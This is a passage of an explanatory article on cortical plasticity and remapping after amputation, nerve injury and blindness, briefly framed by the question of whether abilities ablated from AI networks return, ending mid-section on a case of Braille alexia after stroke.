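# Cortical plasticity after brain damage and what it suggests about removing capabilities from AI systems

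## How brain functions are lost and regained: the basic concepts

Cortical plasticity is the ability of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to make lasting changes in how its nerve cells respond. Everyday learning depends on it, and recovery from brain damage depends on it at least in part. Recovery varies between patients. Some regain the use of a paralyzed hand within months of a stroke, and others never do. Some children who lose much of the brain's language tissue around birth grow up speaking normally, whereas adults with comparable damage usually recover far less.

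Physiologists and psychologists have argued for two centuries about what determines whether a function returns after the brain loses a part specialized for it. Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same question. They can delete or disable the part of a system that seems to carry a particular ability, but they need to know whether the ability will stay gone.

### The cortex, its maps and its plasticity

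Neurons, the brain's signaling cells, influence one another across junctions called synapses. In the cortex, they form areas with different functions. Visual cortex, at the back of the head, handles signals from the eyes. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip over the top of the brain from one side to the other, handles touch, and the primary motor cortex just in front of it sends commands toward the muscles. What an area does depends on the circuits inside it and on its wiring to the rest of the brain. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, a critical review of the classic experiments, Makin and Krakauer (2023) call this combination the area's connectional fingerprint, a term they take from the neuroscientist Richard Passingham and his colleagues.

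Many areas also contain a map. In the touch strip, neighboring patches respond to neighboring parts of the body, so the thumb's patch lies beside the index finger's. To draw such a map, an experimenter touches each finger in turn, records the response at every point and labels each point with the finger that drove it most strongly. This winner-takes-all procedure discards weaker responses, so a point labeled "middle finger" may also respond to the index finger. If the middle finger then goes numb, the experimenter will relabel that point "index finger" even though no connection has changed. The neutral word for such a finding is remapping, which means a measured change in which body part, sense or task drives a patch of cortex, whatever its cause. The best-known examples come from amputation, and researchers still disagree about what causes them.

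Plasticity is any lasting change in how neurons or circuits respond, including the strengthening or weakening of existing connections. Hebbian plasticity, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In the simplest textbook version, the change in the synapse's strength is proportional to the product of the two activities. Unchecked, this would escalate, since a stronger synapse makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens the synapse further. Homeostatic plasticity counteracts this by keeping a neuron's overall activity near a set level. As a side effect, a neuron that loses its main input after an injury becomes more excitable, and inputs that were too weak to make it fire can start to do so. Both mechanisms adjust the influence of existing connections. Forming a new long-range connection would require something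 more, such as the sprouting of axons, the fibers that carry signals out of a neuron.

### Dead tissue and tissue without input

A brain function can disappear because the tissue responsible for it is dead or because that tissue receives no input. A stroke typically kills part of the brain by cutting off its blood supply, and a surgeon may remove tissue to stop epileptic seizures. Lost neurons do not grow back in useful numbers, so any recovery has to come from surviving tissue. Some function returns early as swelling goes down and as diaschisis, a temporary drop in activity in healthy regions connected to the damaged one, lifts (Caronni, Amadei and colleagues, 2026, *How deep is your recovery?*). These processes are over by six to twelve months after a stroke. Patients can still improve after that, and the improvement must come from changes in the surviving neurons.

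Blindness from eye disease, deafness from inner-ear damage and the amputation of an arm all leave the cortex alive but without its usual input. Such tissue may still be able to do its old job. Makin and Krakauer point to cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically and can allow children born deaf to learn to understand speech. Implanting before the first birthday brings substantial benefits, but even children over seven can gain a reasonable amount of hearing. The implants depend on a surviving auditory cortex to receive their signals. Findings about deprived tissue therefore don't transfer directly to patients whose tissue is gone, even though the literature often discusses the two together.

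### Regaining an ability and compensating for its loss

A patient who can no longer move a glass with the right arm can move it with the left. Caronni and colleagues argue that whether this counts as recovery depends on how one states the task. If the task is to move the glass, the patient has recovered, but if it is to move the glass with the right arm, the patient has compensated, which means reaching the same goal by a different method.

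*Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* sets out the definitions of the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable, an international expert group. The group defines "true recovery" as the return of the movement patterns a person had before the injury, and counts new patterns that use intact parts of the body as compensation. A patient can therefore complete a movement successfully without true recovery. For example, some stroke patients reach a glass with the affected arm almost entirely by leaning the trunk forward. They hardly extend the elbow, so their normal joint movement has not returned.

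Caronni and colleagues would describe this patient as recovered at one level and compensating at another. They distinguish six levels, from everyday behavior down through the path of the hand, the joints, the muscles and neural circuits to single neurons, and they prefer treatments that affect the deeper levels. In their view, all recovery from permanent damage is compensation at the level of neurons, because living cells make up for dead ones. This conclusion follows more from their definitions than from any experiment. It is still a useful warning to specify which measurement returned to normal when reporting that a function came back.

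### Four routes back

If the behavior returns even though the original tissue is dead or cut off, four routes could explain the recovery. They differ in how much they require of the remaining tissue.

Unmasking happens when neurons start responding to an input that was already connected to them but was too weak or too inhibited to have a visible effect. Makin and Krakauer open their case with a mouse experiment that illustrates this. Each large whisker of a mouse has its own cluster of neurons in touch cortex, called a barrel, but some cells in each barrel also respond to neighboring whiskers. Experimenters destroyed one whisker's barrel with a small stroke. If the neighboring barrels had rewired to take over, more of their cells should have responded to that whisker after the stroke than before, but the experimenters found no increase. Cells that already responded to the whisker did respond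 more strongly, but only after the experimenters plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on this one.

A function can also recover through the homologous area, the matching area in the opposite hemisphere. Language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, but scans of healthy speakers also show weaker activity in the corresponding regions on the right. After early damage to the left hemisphere, those right-hemisphere regions can support language. Makin and Krakauer attribute this to latent capacity, an ability that the surviving tissue already had in weak form before the damage.

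Surviving pathways can also grow stronger. A stroke in motor cortex often spares some of the connections from the cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord, and these may be sparse at first but improve with training. This closely resembles unmasking, since both rely on connections that existed before the injury, but a surviving pathway was already contributing to the function, whereas an unmasked input had little or no visible effect.

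The remaining possibility is that an area starts to do something it could not do before. Popular accounts of a brain that "rewires itself" usually refer to this. It requires far more of the cortex than the other routes do, and the evidence for it is the most contested.

### What counts as reorganization

Makin and Krakauer reserve the word reorganization for a new function of this kind, and they set three criteria for it:

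1. The area receives a new input or, in motor cortex, produces a new output.
2. The area performs a new computation, one that the same area does not perform in a typical brain.
3. The rest of the brain uses the result, so that the change matters for behavior.

An experiment on newborn ferrets comes close to meeting all of them. Researchers rerouted nerve fibers from the eyes into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound signals to auditory cortex. When the animals were grown, their auditory cortex responded to visual input, and patches of it responded most strongly to lines of a particular orientation, much as in visual cortex. In a follow-up, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and destroyed the normal visual relay so that the animals had to rely on the new route. The ferrets could still tell a light from a sound. After the researchers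 also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to respond to the light, but not to the sound.

Makin and Krakauer nonetheless decline to call this reorganization. They argue that detecting a light takes only a generic operation that a sensory area can apply to any signal it receives, and that nobody showed that the ferrets used the orientation map for anything. They also note that the input had to be supplied by surgery. The objection is fair, but requiring a new computation has a weakness, because whether a computation is new depends on how finely one describes it. The ferrets' auditory cortex was applying its old computation to new input if that computation is described as "picking out a signal", but was performing a new one if it is described as "responding to the orientation of a line". Much of the argument over blindness depends on the same choice of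 description.

Many researchers who study blindness use the word "reorganization" more loosely. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three criteria as a reasonable test for reorganization in the strict sense. They keep the phrase "functional reorganization" because it is conventional in their field, but use it to describe a change in the conditions under which visual areas become active and in how those areas interact with other brain systems. Someone who uses the phrase this way does not have to show that the old computation has gone or that new fibers have grown. Two research teams can therefore agree on all the measurements from the same scans, yet one can report reorganization and the other deny it.

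Researchers disagree about whether cortical areas can take on new functions. Xiao and colleagues doubt that unmasking can explain activity in blind people's visual cortex that varies with the difficulty of a sentence or calculation. Some researchers go further and propose that human cortex is pluripotent at birth, able to take on a broad range of unrelated functions. Makin and Krakauer reply that if areas could change functions this way, the cortex would be much less specialized than in the classical view.

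### Localized or distributed: the older dispute

Scientists were already disputing how specialized the cortex is in 1824, when the French physiologist Pierre Flourens argued that it works as a unit and that mental processes have no separate seats in it. Later experiments suggested that they do have separate seats. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* recounts an 1881 debate between Friedrich Goltz, who opposed localization, and David Ferrier, who defended it, that seemed to settle the issue in Ferrier's favor. The American psychologist Karl Lashley reopened it in the 1920s. He taught rats a maze, destroyed part of their cortex and tested whether they still knew the way. In one experiment, described by Gruevska (2022) in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, 19 rats had injuries covering between 14 and 50 percent of the cortex. Summarizing such results in *Basic Neural Mechanisms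 in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) wrote that memory loss grew with the amount of damage and, within wide limits, did not depend on its location. The rats also relearned quickly. From this work he drew two principles, which Liggieri (2026) restates in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*. Equipotentiality holds that any area of cortex can serve learning and memory as well as any other, and mass action holds that the impairment depends on how much tissue is missing.

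The rat data supported a weaker claim than that of an undivided cortex. Lashley himself allowed that the cells for a habit might be specialized but widely scattered. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk, who repeated the experiment, objected that the hot instrument used to make the lesions could damage more tissue than a microscope would reveal, so nobody could reliably match an injury to its effect in a brain this small. Lashley's later statements were also more moderate. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, reported that some abilities depend on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way, while others decline with the extent of the injury. By 1950, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex, so different areas could still be specialized. On that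 view, the effect of an injury depends on the ability and on how widely the brain had distributed it beforehand.

### The corresponding question about AI

Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also have to find out whether an ability sits in one place or is spread out. A network turns an input, such as text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that govern those steps, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A component is any part of the network that researchers can single out, such as an artificial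 neuron, an entire layer, or one of the parallel subnetworks that some designs contain. Ablation means switching off or deleting a component to see what changes. It is the counterpart of Lashley's lesions, except that researchers can undo it if they have kept a copy of the weights.

A brain keeps changing after an injury even without training, but a network's weights ordinarily stay fixed until someone trains it further. Studying recovery in AI systems therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the remaining components supply the missing capability immediately after an ablation, with no change to the weights. If they don't, the second is whether further training restores the capability, and how much training that takes.

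## What happens in a cortical map when its input stops

Touch cortex is convenient for studying living cortex that has lost its input. An experimenter can cut a nerve in the arm without touching the brain, and the map of the body is orderly enough that changes are easy to see. Much of the textbook evidence that the brain reassigns its territory comes from such experiments on adult monkeys.

### Finger maps in monkeys

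In the early 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues used touch to map the hand area of the cortex in monkeys. In one experiment they amputated the middle finger. When they mapped the cortex again, neurons in the area that had responded to the middle finger now responded to the index and ring fingers.

In another experiment, researchers cut the median nerve, which carries touch from the palm side of the thumb, index and middle fingers. By 144 days after the cut, the part of the cortex that had served this nerve responded to touch on the back of the hand. Makin and Krakauer point out that most of this change was already present on the day of the cut. Nerve fibers can't grow into new territory that quickly, so signals from the back of the hand must have been reaching those neurons before the cut.

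A neuron's receptive field is the patch of skin where touch makes it fire. Just after the cut, the newly exposed receptive fields were large and disorganized, and two neurons far apart in the cortex could respond to much the same skin. Over the following weeks and months, the fields became more precise, and the overlap between two neurons' fields came to depend on how far apart the neurons were, as it does in a normal map.

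Unmasking can account for this sequence without any new long-range wiring:

1. Before the injury, a neuron in the median nerve's territory receives strong input from the palm side of the hand and weak input from the back. Inhibition keeps the weak input from making the neuron fire.
2. Cutting the nerve removes the strong input, and inhibition drops within minutes or hours. Touch on the back of the hand now makes the neuron fire.
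3. Over the following months, Hebbian plasticity sharpens the response. Neighboring points on the skin tend to be active together, so their synapses onto the same neuron strengthen together, and an orderly map emerges.

The slow phase is a lasting change in the cortex, so nobody disputes that plasticity occurs, but it's less clear that the change is useful. If the new territory had given the cortex more power to process input from the neighboring fingers, those fingers should have become more sensitive. Makin and Krakauer cite studies of people who had lost a finger, which found that the adjacent fingers were no better at detecting light touch or fine spatial detail.

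### Face responses in the hand area

Tim Pons and colleagues reported a larger change in 1991. They recorded from macaques that had lost all feeling in one arm years earlier, when surgeons cut its sensory nerves. Neurons in the hand area now responded to touch on the lower face.

The face lies next to the hand in the cortical map, but their touch signals reach the cortex by separate routes. Signals from the hand pass through the cuneate nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, and those from the face arrive through the trigeminal nerve. Within the cortex, very few fibers cross the border between the two areas. Unmasking of local connections therefore seemed an unlikely explanation, and many researchers concluded that new connections had grown across the cortex.

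Later experiments located the change below the cortex. Kambi and colleagues studied monkeys whose dorsal columns, the spinal tracts that carry touch from the hand, had been severed. Qi, Kaas and Reed (2014) report in *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss* that a complete cut at first silences the hand area entirely. Face responses appear there later. These responses disappeared when Kambi's team inactivated the cuneate nucleus, the brainstem relay for touch from the hand, but remained when the team inactivated the cortex's own face area. De Oliveira and Miranda (2014), in *Are the mechanisms driving somatosensory reorganization cortical or subcortical?*, say this contradicts the view that the cortex drives such changes. The face signal evidently enters the hand's pathway in the brainstem and follows it to the cortex.

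*The effect of dorsal column lesions in the primary somatosensory cortex* notes that Pons himself had suggested the change occurred in the brainstem. It also cites tracer studies in which fibers from intact body parts sprouted into zones that had lost their input. New growth may therefore be part of the explanation after all, but it would be below the cortex, and the hand area would be receiving a different signal through its existing connections.

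Makin and Krakauer add that face responses are much weaker in the hand area than in the face area, and that brain scans of people with both hands already show a faint, orderly pattern of face responses in the hand area. In *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys*, the face representation expanded only slightly in an animal whose dorsal columns researchers had cut nine days after birth, even though the same injury in adults leads to a large expansion. The paper offers no firm explanation for the difference.

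### Phantom hands and phantom pain

The monkey results seemed to explain why some amputees say they feel a touch on their missing hand when someone touches their face. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, experimenters brushed amputees' faces with a cotton swab and evoked such sensations in 42.1 percent of those who had lost an upper limb. The paper takes this as evidence that the cortex had changed.

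Makin and Krakauer are skeptical because asking amputees about sensations in a phantom hand may prompt them to report some. In studies with suitable controls, amputees reported these sensations no more often in the phantom hand than in their intact hand, and no more often than people who had never lost a limb. A report of a phantom touch is therefore weak evidence about how the cortex is wired.

Earlier scanning studies had also linked the supposed takeover to phantom limb pain. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, compared 17 amputees with 21 people who had both hands. In the amputees, the center of the lip area lay on average 7.8 mm closer to the hand area on the side of the brain that had served the missing hand than on the other side. But the lip area had not extended into the hand area,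 and the size of the shift was unrelated to pain. Results varied widely among the amputees, and in five of them the difference went the other way. Without scans from before the amputations, the researchers could not tell how much of this variation had already existed.

### How an analysis can create a takeover

In a winner-takes-all map, removing one body part from the comparison guarantees that its territory will be assigned to another. Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, tested how much of the classic finding this effect could explain. They scanned the touch cortex of healthy volunteers at a resolution of 1 mm, in one session with the right index finger numbed and in another without the anesthetic. The block worked well, reducing volunteers' accuracy at judging the orientation of a grating with that finger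 from 98 percent to 53 percent, about what guessing would give.

The researchers first mapped all five fingers in the normal session but left the index finger out of the map for the numbed session, as an experimenter would have to do after an amputation. The thumb and middle finger appeared to invade the index finger's territory. But when the researchers left the index finger out of the normal session's map too, they found a similar "invasion" in the healthy, un-numbed hand. Comparing the two four-finger maps showed no detectable effect of the nerve block on the territory. When both maps included all five fingers, the neighboring fingers showed only a borderline gain (p = 0.051).

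The neighboring fingers also produced no more activity in the index finger's territory than before. The block did make the areas for the other fingers about 22 percent less selective, which fits a hand map in which the fingers' areas overlap heavily, so that losing one affects the rest.

A nerve block lasts only hours, so the experiment can't rule out the slow retuning seen in monkeys. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the borders shift in a sharp, all-or-nothing way, but they don't claim that every case of remapping is an artifact. To find out what happens over years, researchers needed to scan the same people before and after an amputation.

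### Three people scanned before and after losing an arm

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, spent seven years finding suitable participants. They recruited 18 people who were preparing for an amputation, scanned six before surgery, and completed the study with three. One had a malformation of the blood vessels, another had a tumor, and the third had a disorder that had caused repeated fractures. They scanned each of the three twice before surgery and again three and six months after it. They scanned one participant again at 18 months and another at five years. They also scanned 16 people with both arms four times on a similar schedule, to show how much a map varies between sessions.

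In the scanner, participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, they tried to tap the fingers of the phantom hand, which all three could still feel and move at will. These attempts differed from imagined movements because they contracted the muscles in the remaining part of the arm and activated the cortex more.

The team first checked whether the hand's activity had moved. They divided the touch strip into 49 numbered segments and calculated a center of gravity:

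COG = Σ(i × βᵢ) / Σβᵢ

Here βᵢ is the activity in segment i. If lip activity had spread into the hand area, its center of gravity should have moved toward the hand area. Six months after surgery, the centers of gravity for the hand, each finger and the lips had shifted no more than in the control group. Lip activity inside the hand area was also within the normal range at each participant's last scan.

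The researchers also compared activity in each voxel, the smallest unit of volume in a scan, because a center of gravity can stay in place while the detailed pattern around it changes. For each finger, the correlation between the patterns before surgery and six months after it was between 0.68 and 0.91, which was typical of the controls. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell pairs of fingers apart using scans from before the amputation, and tested it on the phantom fingers. They also ran the test in reverse. Accuracy was about 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, for the participant scanned at 18 months and the one whose last scan was at six months. It was 67 percent for the participant scanned at five years, who had limited control of the fingers even before surgery and whose finger patterns had been harder to tell apart from the start.

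In two participants, however, the finger patterns were somewhat less distinct at the last scan than at the beginning. Schone and colleagues attribute this to the long gap between the scans, which is plausible but hard to check because they had no control scans after a similarly long gap. They also compared the three participants with 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier, and found similar hand and lip maps.

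### Objections and replies

Three people is a small sample. Schone and colleagues reply that each participant serves as their own baseline, and that the results agreed across participants despite differences in disease and surgery. This is a good defense of their main conclusion, that amputation does not cause a large-scale takeover, but a weaker one of their claim that plasticity driven by lost input is marginal, because comparing one patient with 16 controls could easily miss a small change.

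The neuroscientist Ben Godde raises a different problem in Askham (2025), *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*. The monkey researchers touched the skin, whereas the human participants moved or tried to move. Commands from the motor system could have kept the hand map active and hidden changes in a map driven by touch. Makin, the study's senior author, answers that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so a spreading lip map would have shown up. This answer works for the lips, but nobody can run the equivalent test on a missing hand, and Schone and colleagues themselves propose that signals from elsewhere in the brain help to maintain its map.

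Godde also suggests that the participants' injured arms may have sent weaker signals long before surgery, so some change may already have occurred. Their hand activity before the amputation looked normal compared with the controls, which counts against a large change but doesn't rule out a subtle one. He also argues that unmasking should be called functional reorganization because it changes how neurons respond, but this is a disagreement more about the term than about the data.

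The scans were also much coarser than the monkey recordings. Each 2 mm voxel contained many neurons, so individual neurons could have changed their tuning without altering the overall pattern. Makin accepts that other aspects of the hand's representation may have shifted. Schone attributes the monkey findings to the winner-takes-all method, because the researchers could not touch a missing finger.

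Amputation may not silence the cortex completely, either. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), the neurophysiologist Juan de los Reyes Aguilar says that the sensory neurons survive and can go on sending signals. He expects more reorganization after spinal cord injury, which blocks those signals. He also says surgeons had attached the participants' cut nerves to other muscles, but only one of the three had that procedure. Still, Schone agrees in a University of Cambridge announcement that severed nerves can send noisy signals to the brain. Makin and Krakauer describe a patient paralyzed by a spinal injury who had electrodes implanted in the hand area of touch cortex. Stimulating that area produced sensations only in the hand he could no longer feel.

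### When the input comes back scrambled

A more recent study, *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* (Weber, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), did use touch, applying vibration to the fingertips of 21 patients with surgically repaired hand nerves and 30 healthy people. The patients' fingers were about as easy to tell apart overall as those of the healthy people, but their arrangement in the map was abnormal, especially around the middle finger.

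These patients' input had been scrambled as well as interrupted. When a cut nerve regrows, its fibers have no guide back to their original places, so a fiber that once served the middle finger may end up in the ring finger. Weber and colleagues think this scrambling probably explains the altered maps and that the cortical circuitry may have remained largely stable. That explanation fits less well with their finding that the map for the uninjured hand was also less typical than in healthy people, although its nerves had never been cut. They found no credible link between the altered maps and how well patients could use or feel with the repaired hand.

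### A map that outlasts its input

Experience seems to matter for forming the map. Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation*, asked 18 amputees to move their missing fingers, on average 18 years after the loss. The pattern of similarities between fingers was statistically indistinguishable from that of people with both hands. Even three amputees with little or no phantom sensation showed it, so a vivid phantom can't be what maintains it. Thirteen people born without a hand did not show the normal pattern. Root, Muret and colleagues (2022), in *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex*, found changes in the face map of people born without a hand, but not in people who had lost one later.

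In adults, cortex that loses its usual input can keep its old organization for years, possibly decades, and can use it again if the input returns. Makin and Krakauer describe an amputee who received a hand transplant. Touching the new hand activated the old hand area about as strongly as in people who had never lost a hand, and there was no sign that the face area had expanded into it.

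## What the visual cortex does in blind people

After an amputation, touch cortex largely keeps the map it had before. The visual cortex of someone born blind has never received working input from the eyes, so it has no earlier visual function to keep. Yet it becomes active when the person reads Braille, listens to a sentence or does mental arithmetic. Researchers call this a cross-modal response, meaning one sense drives cortex that usually serves another.

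Most of the visual cortex lies in the occipital lobe. Signals from the eyes first reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, and the higher-order visual areas around it process them further. Some of these areas respond to touch and sound even in sighted people, so such responses are more surprising in V1.

Vision involves more than a third of the cortex in primates, according to Xiao and colleagues. It has been hard to establish whether this tissue does anything useful for blind people, because a brain scan can show that it is active but not that they need it. To test that, researchers have to disrupt the tissue and see what goes wrong.

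### Responses to touch and sound

In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that V1 became active when blind people read Braille, a demanding task for the fingertips. Makin and Krakauer mention readers who distinguish dots about 2.3 mm apart while reading 7.5 characters per second on average.

The visual cortex of blind people can respond to touch without years of Braille practice. Sadato, Okada and colleagues (2004), in *Tactile discrimination activates the visual cortex of the recently blind*, found similar responses in people who had recently lost their sight and had never learned Braille. Blindness may not be necessary either. In *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains*, sighted beginners showed increased activity in part of the occipital lobe within their first week of lessons, and the increase was still there after a three-month break. Earlier studies of sighted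 learners had given mixed results. One found no significant increase during reading by touch, and another found an increase only on the right side.

Hearing also activates the visual cortex in blind people. Sighted people use areas in the upper part of the occipital lobe to judge where things are. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that the same areas respond when blind people judge where a sound comes from, and that the response is clearer in those who lost their sight early.

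### Memory, language and arithmetic

In a 2003 experiment, researchers scanned ten people born blind using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. During the scan, the participants silently recalled lists of abstract words they had learned a week earlier. Six of the ten had significant activity in the primary visual cortex (V1), compared with none of the sighted volunteers. Neither sensation nor imagery easily explains this activity, because the participants had nothing to feel or listen to and abstract words are hard to picture. In the left hemisphere, V1 responded more strongly to recalling words than to reading them in Braille.

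Six months after the scan, the blind participants correctly recognized 80 percent of the words and the sighted participants 69 percent. Blind participants with more V1 activity during recall recognized more words (r = 0.74). V1 activity also correlated with scores on a standard memory test, but not with IQ or years of education.

With so few people, these correlations are imprecise. For a correlation of 0.74 in a group of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers thought the additional cortex improved memory, but successful recall elsewhere in the brain could also send more activity to V1. They thought this second explanation less likely, partly because nearly all the participants had recalled the lists perfectly at the time of the scan.

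Later experiments varied the language. Xiao and colleagues report that the occipital cortex of people born blind responds more to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and more to sentences with complicated grammar than to simple ones. People with stronger responses also did better on the grammar tasks. Spoken arithmetic also activates the occipital cortex, and the response changes with the problem's difficulty. Language, long-term memory and the control of attention and effort activate partly different areas of the occipital cortex.

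The contrast with sighted people is less clear than these findings might suggest. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people as they listened to words. The visual cortex responded more strongly in the blind group, but part of the difference came from activity in the sighted group falling below its resting level. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex*, however, reports that speech activates V1 in sighted people. If that is right, the response in blind people may be a stronger version of one that sighted people also have. In *Reduced lateralization of the language network in the blind*, both speech and reading activated V1 more in blind people than in sighted people, which would fit either account.

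### Why activity does not show use

An area can be active without contributing to the task. Makin and Krakauer point out that unmasking could produce responses to touch and sound in visual cortex that receives no visual input. A scan would show these responses as increased activity even if the rest of the brain did not use them.

An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* describes an experiment in which 22 people who had been blind from birth or an early age did up to four tasks: judging sizes by touch, holding items in memory, comparing durations and making rapid movements. Almost the entire occipital cortex became active in the hard version of every task, as did the multiple-demand regions, which are frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of mental effort.

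Activity that increases with the difficulty of a sum may reflect general effort more than arithmetic. Effort is a less convincing explanation for the separate patches that Xiao and colleagues describe, since it should affect all of them alike. But even a patch that responded only to grammar might not help the person understand a sentence. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that spoken words activated early visual areas in people born blind, but that the patterns of activity there were a poor guide to fine differences in meaning. The paper leaves open whether these areas matter for understanding words at all.

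### Disrupting the visual cortex

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) offers a more direct test. An experimenter holds a coil against the scalp and delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex below fire and disrupts what they were doing. In an example from *Transcranial brain stimulation*, a picture appears for one or two milliseconds. V1 processes it a little over 60 milliseconds later, and a pulse at about that time can prevent the person from seeing it. Researchers sometimes call this effect a "virtual lesion". If TMS over an area makes people worse at a task, that area was probably contributing to the task.

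In 1997, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the occipital cortex of people who had been blind from an early age while they identified Braille characters or embossed Roman letters by touch. The pulses caused errors with both and distorted what the participants felt, but had no effect on sighted people reading embossed letters by touch. According to Makin and Krakauer, Braille errors doubled compared with a control condition in which the magnetic coil discharged into the air.

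In the same experiment, stimulating the visual cortex also disrupted Braille reading more than stimulating the hand area of touch cortex did. Makin and Krakauer see this as a warning sign, because the result is odd if the visual cortex is merely helping with touch. Their objection has some force, but it assumes that the pulses disrupted both areas equally, which error rates can't show. The visual cortex might also have been contributing something other than touch, such as word recognition.

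A 2004 experiment tested language without any touch. Nine people who had lost their sight before the age of four (one kept some vision until 26) and nine sighted people heard nouns and answered each with a suitable verb, such as "eat" for "apple". Half a second of repetitive TMS began as soon as the noun ended, so it could not interfere with hearing the word. Each participant answered 40 nouns per stimulation site. The table shows the average percentage of wrong answers, calculated from the participants' individual scores.

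| Site of stimulation | Blind participants | Sighted participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sham (coil tilted away) | 10% | 10% |
| Right touch cortex | 9% | 13% |
| Left V1 | 16% | 11% |
| Left lateral occipital cortex | 18% | 11% |
| Left prefrontal cortex | 13% | 23% |

In the blind group, stimulating V1 caused significantly more errors than sham stimulation or stimulation of the touch cortex, with two or three additional mistakes in 40 nouns. Most errors were verbs with the wrong meaning, such as "jump" for "apple", and participants almost never had trouble pronouncing their answers. In sighted people, only stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, which contains language areas, had a significant effect.

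These results don't prove that V1 itself was processing the words. Repetitive TMS also affects areas connected to the one under the coil, as Makin and Krakauer emphasize. The 2004 researchers used weak pulses and a focused coil to limit this, but acknowledged that they might have disrupted communication between the occipital cortex and the frontal language areas. The lack of an effect in sighted people doesn't rule this out, because blindness seems to strengthen the links between those regions, so a disturbance could spread further in a blind person's brain.

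TMS has also impaired blind people's ability to locate sounds, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), pulses over the visual cortex made some blind participants feel touches on their fingers, while sighted participants reported only flashes of light. Stimulation spreading to the touch cortex could also explain these sensations.

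### Using timing to narrow the possibilities

Matuszewski, Bola and colleagues (2025), in *Similar computational hierarchies for reading and speech in the occipital cortex*, varied the place and timing of the pulses in 13 people born blind, who read Braille, and 13 sighted people, who read print. They stimulated either the early visual cortex (V1 and perhaps its close neighbors) or a higher-order area on the underside of the brain that helps sighted people recognize written words. If stimulation of one area spread to the other, we might expect pulses over either to have similar effects at similar times.

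Early visual cortex contributed to reading both soon after a word appeared and later, while the higher-order area contributed only later. Blind and sighted readers showed the same pattern, with both real words and pronounceable nonsense words. The comparison with sighted readers is useful because nobody doubts that they need early visual cortex to read print.

An early pulse thus disrupted reading when applied over the early visual cortex but not over the higher-order area. Immediate spread from one area to the other cannot easily explain this, although the disturbance could still have reached the higher-order area later or spread outside the visual cortex. For speech, by contrast, stimulation had an effect only in the blind group, and only on meaningful words. Together with the 2004 experiment, these results make it likely that the visual cortex contributes to language in people born blind,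 but the contribution may be small, and its nature is still unclear.

### A response without a detectable role

TMS does not always confirm what a scan suggests. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex*, studied S, a person with very poor sight who could read both highly magnified print and Braille. Touching Braille activated the part of S's visual cortex that normally serves the center of vision, but TMS gave no sign that this part was involved in telling the characters apart.

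S still had some sight, which the researchers suggest may have limited how far the visual cortex could take on a role in touch. The negative result is also weak evidence, because it comes from one person and the pulses may not have disrupted enough tissue. Even so, anyone who had seen only the scans would probably have concluded that S was using the visual cortex to read Braille.

Some sighted people show the opposite result. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, nine sighted people who had completed a Braille course judged by touch whether strings of Braille characters were real words. TMS over the visual word form area, a higher-order region that responds to written words, made them less accurate (p = 0.016).

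*Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes an even faster change. Sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days while learning to distinguish Braille characters. On the fifth day, TMS over the occipital cortex made them worse at the task, but it did not impair volunteers who had trained without blindfolds. The effect was gone a day after the blindfolds came off. The speed of the change suggests that it relied on connections that already existed, as in the monkeys whose maps changed on the day a nerve was cut.

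### Strokes and implanted electrodes

A real lesion avoids some of the problems with TMS because researchers don't have to infer whether the tissue was disrupted. *Alexia for Braille Following Bilateral Occipital Stroke in an Early Blind Woman* (Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues, 2000) describes a proficient Braille reader, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged both occipital lobes. Her sense of touch otherwise seemed unchanged.

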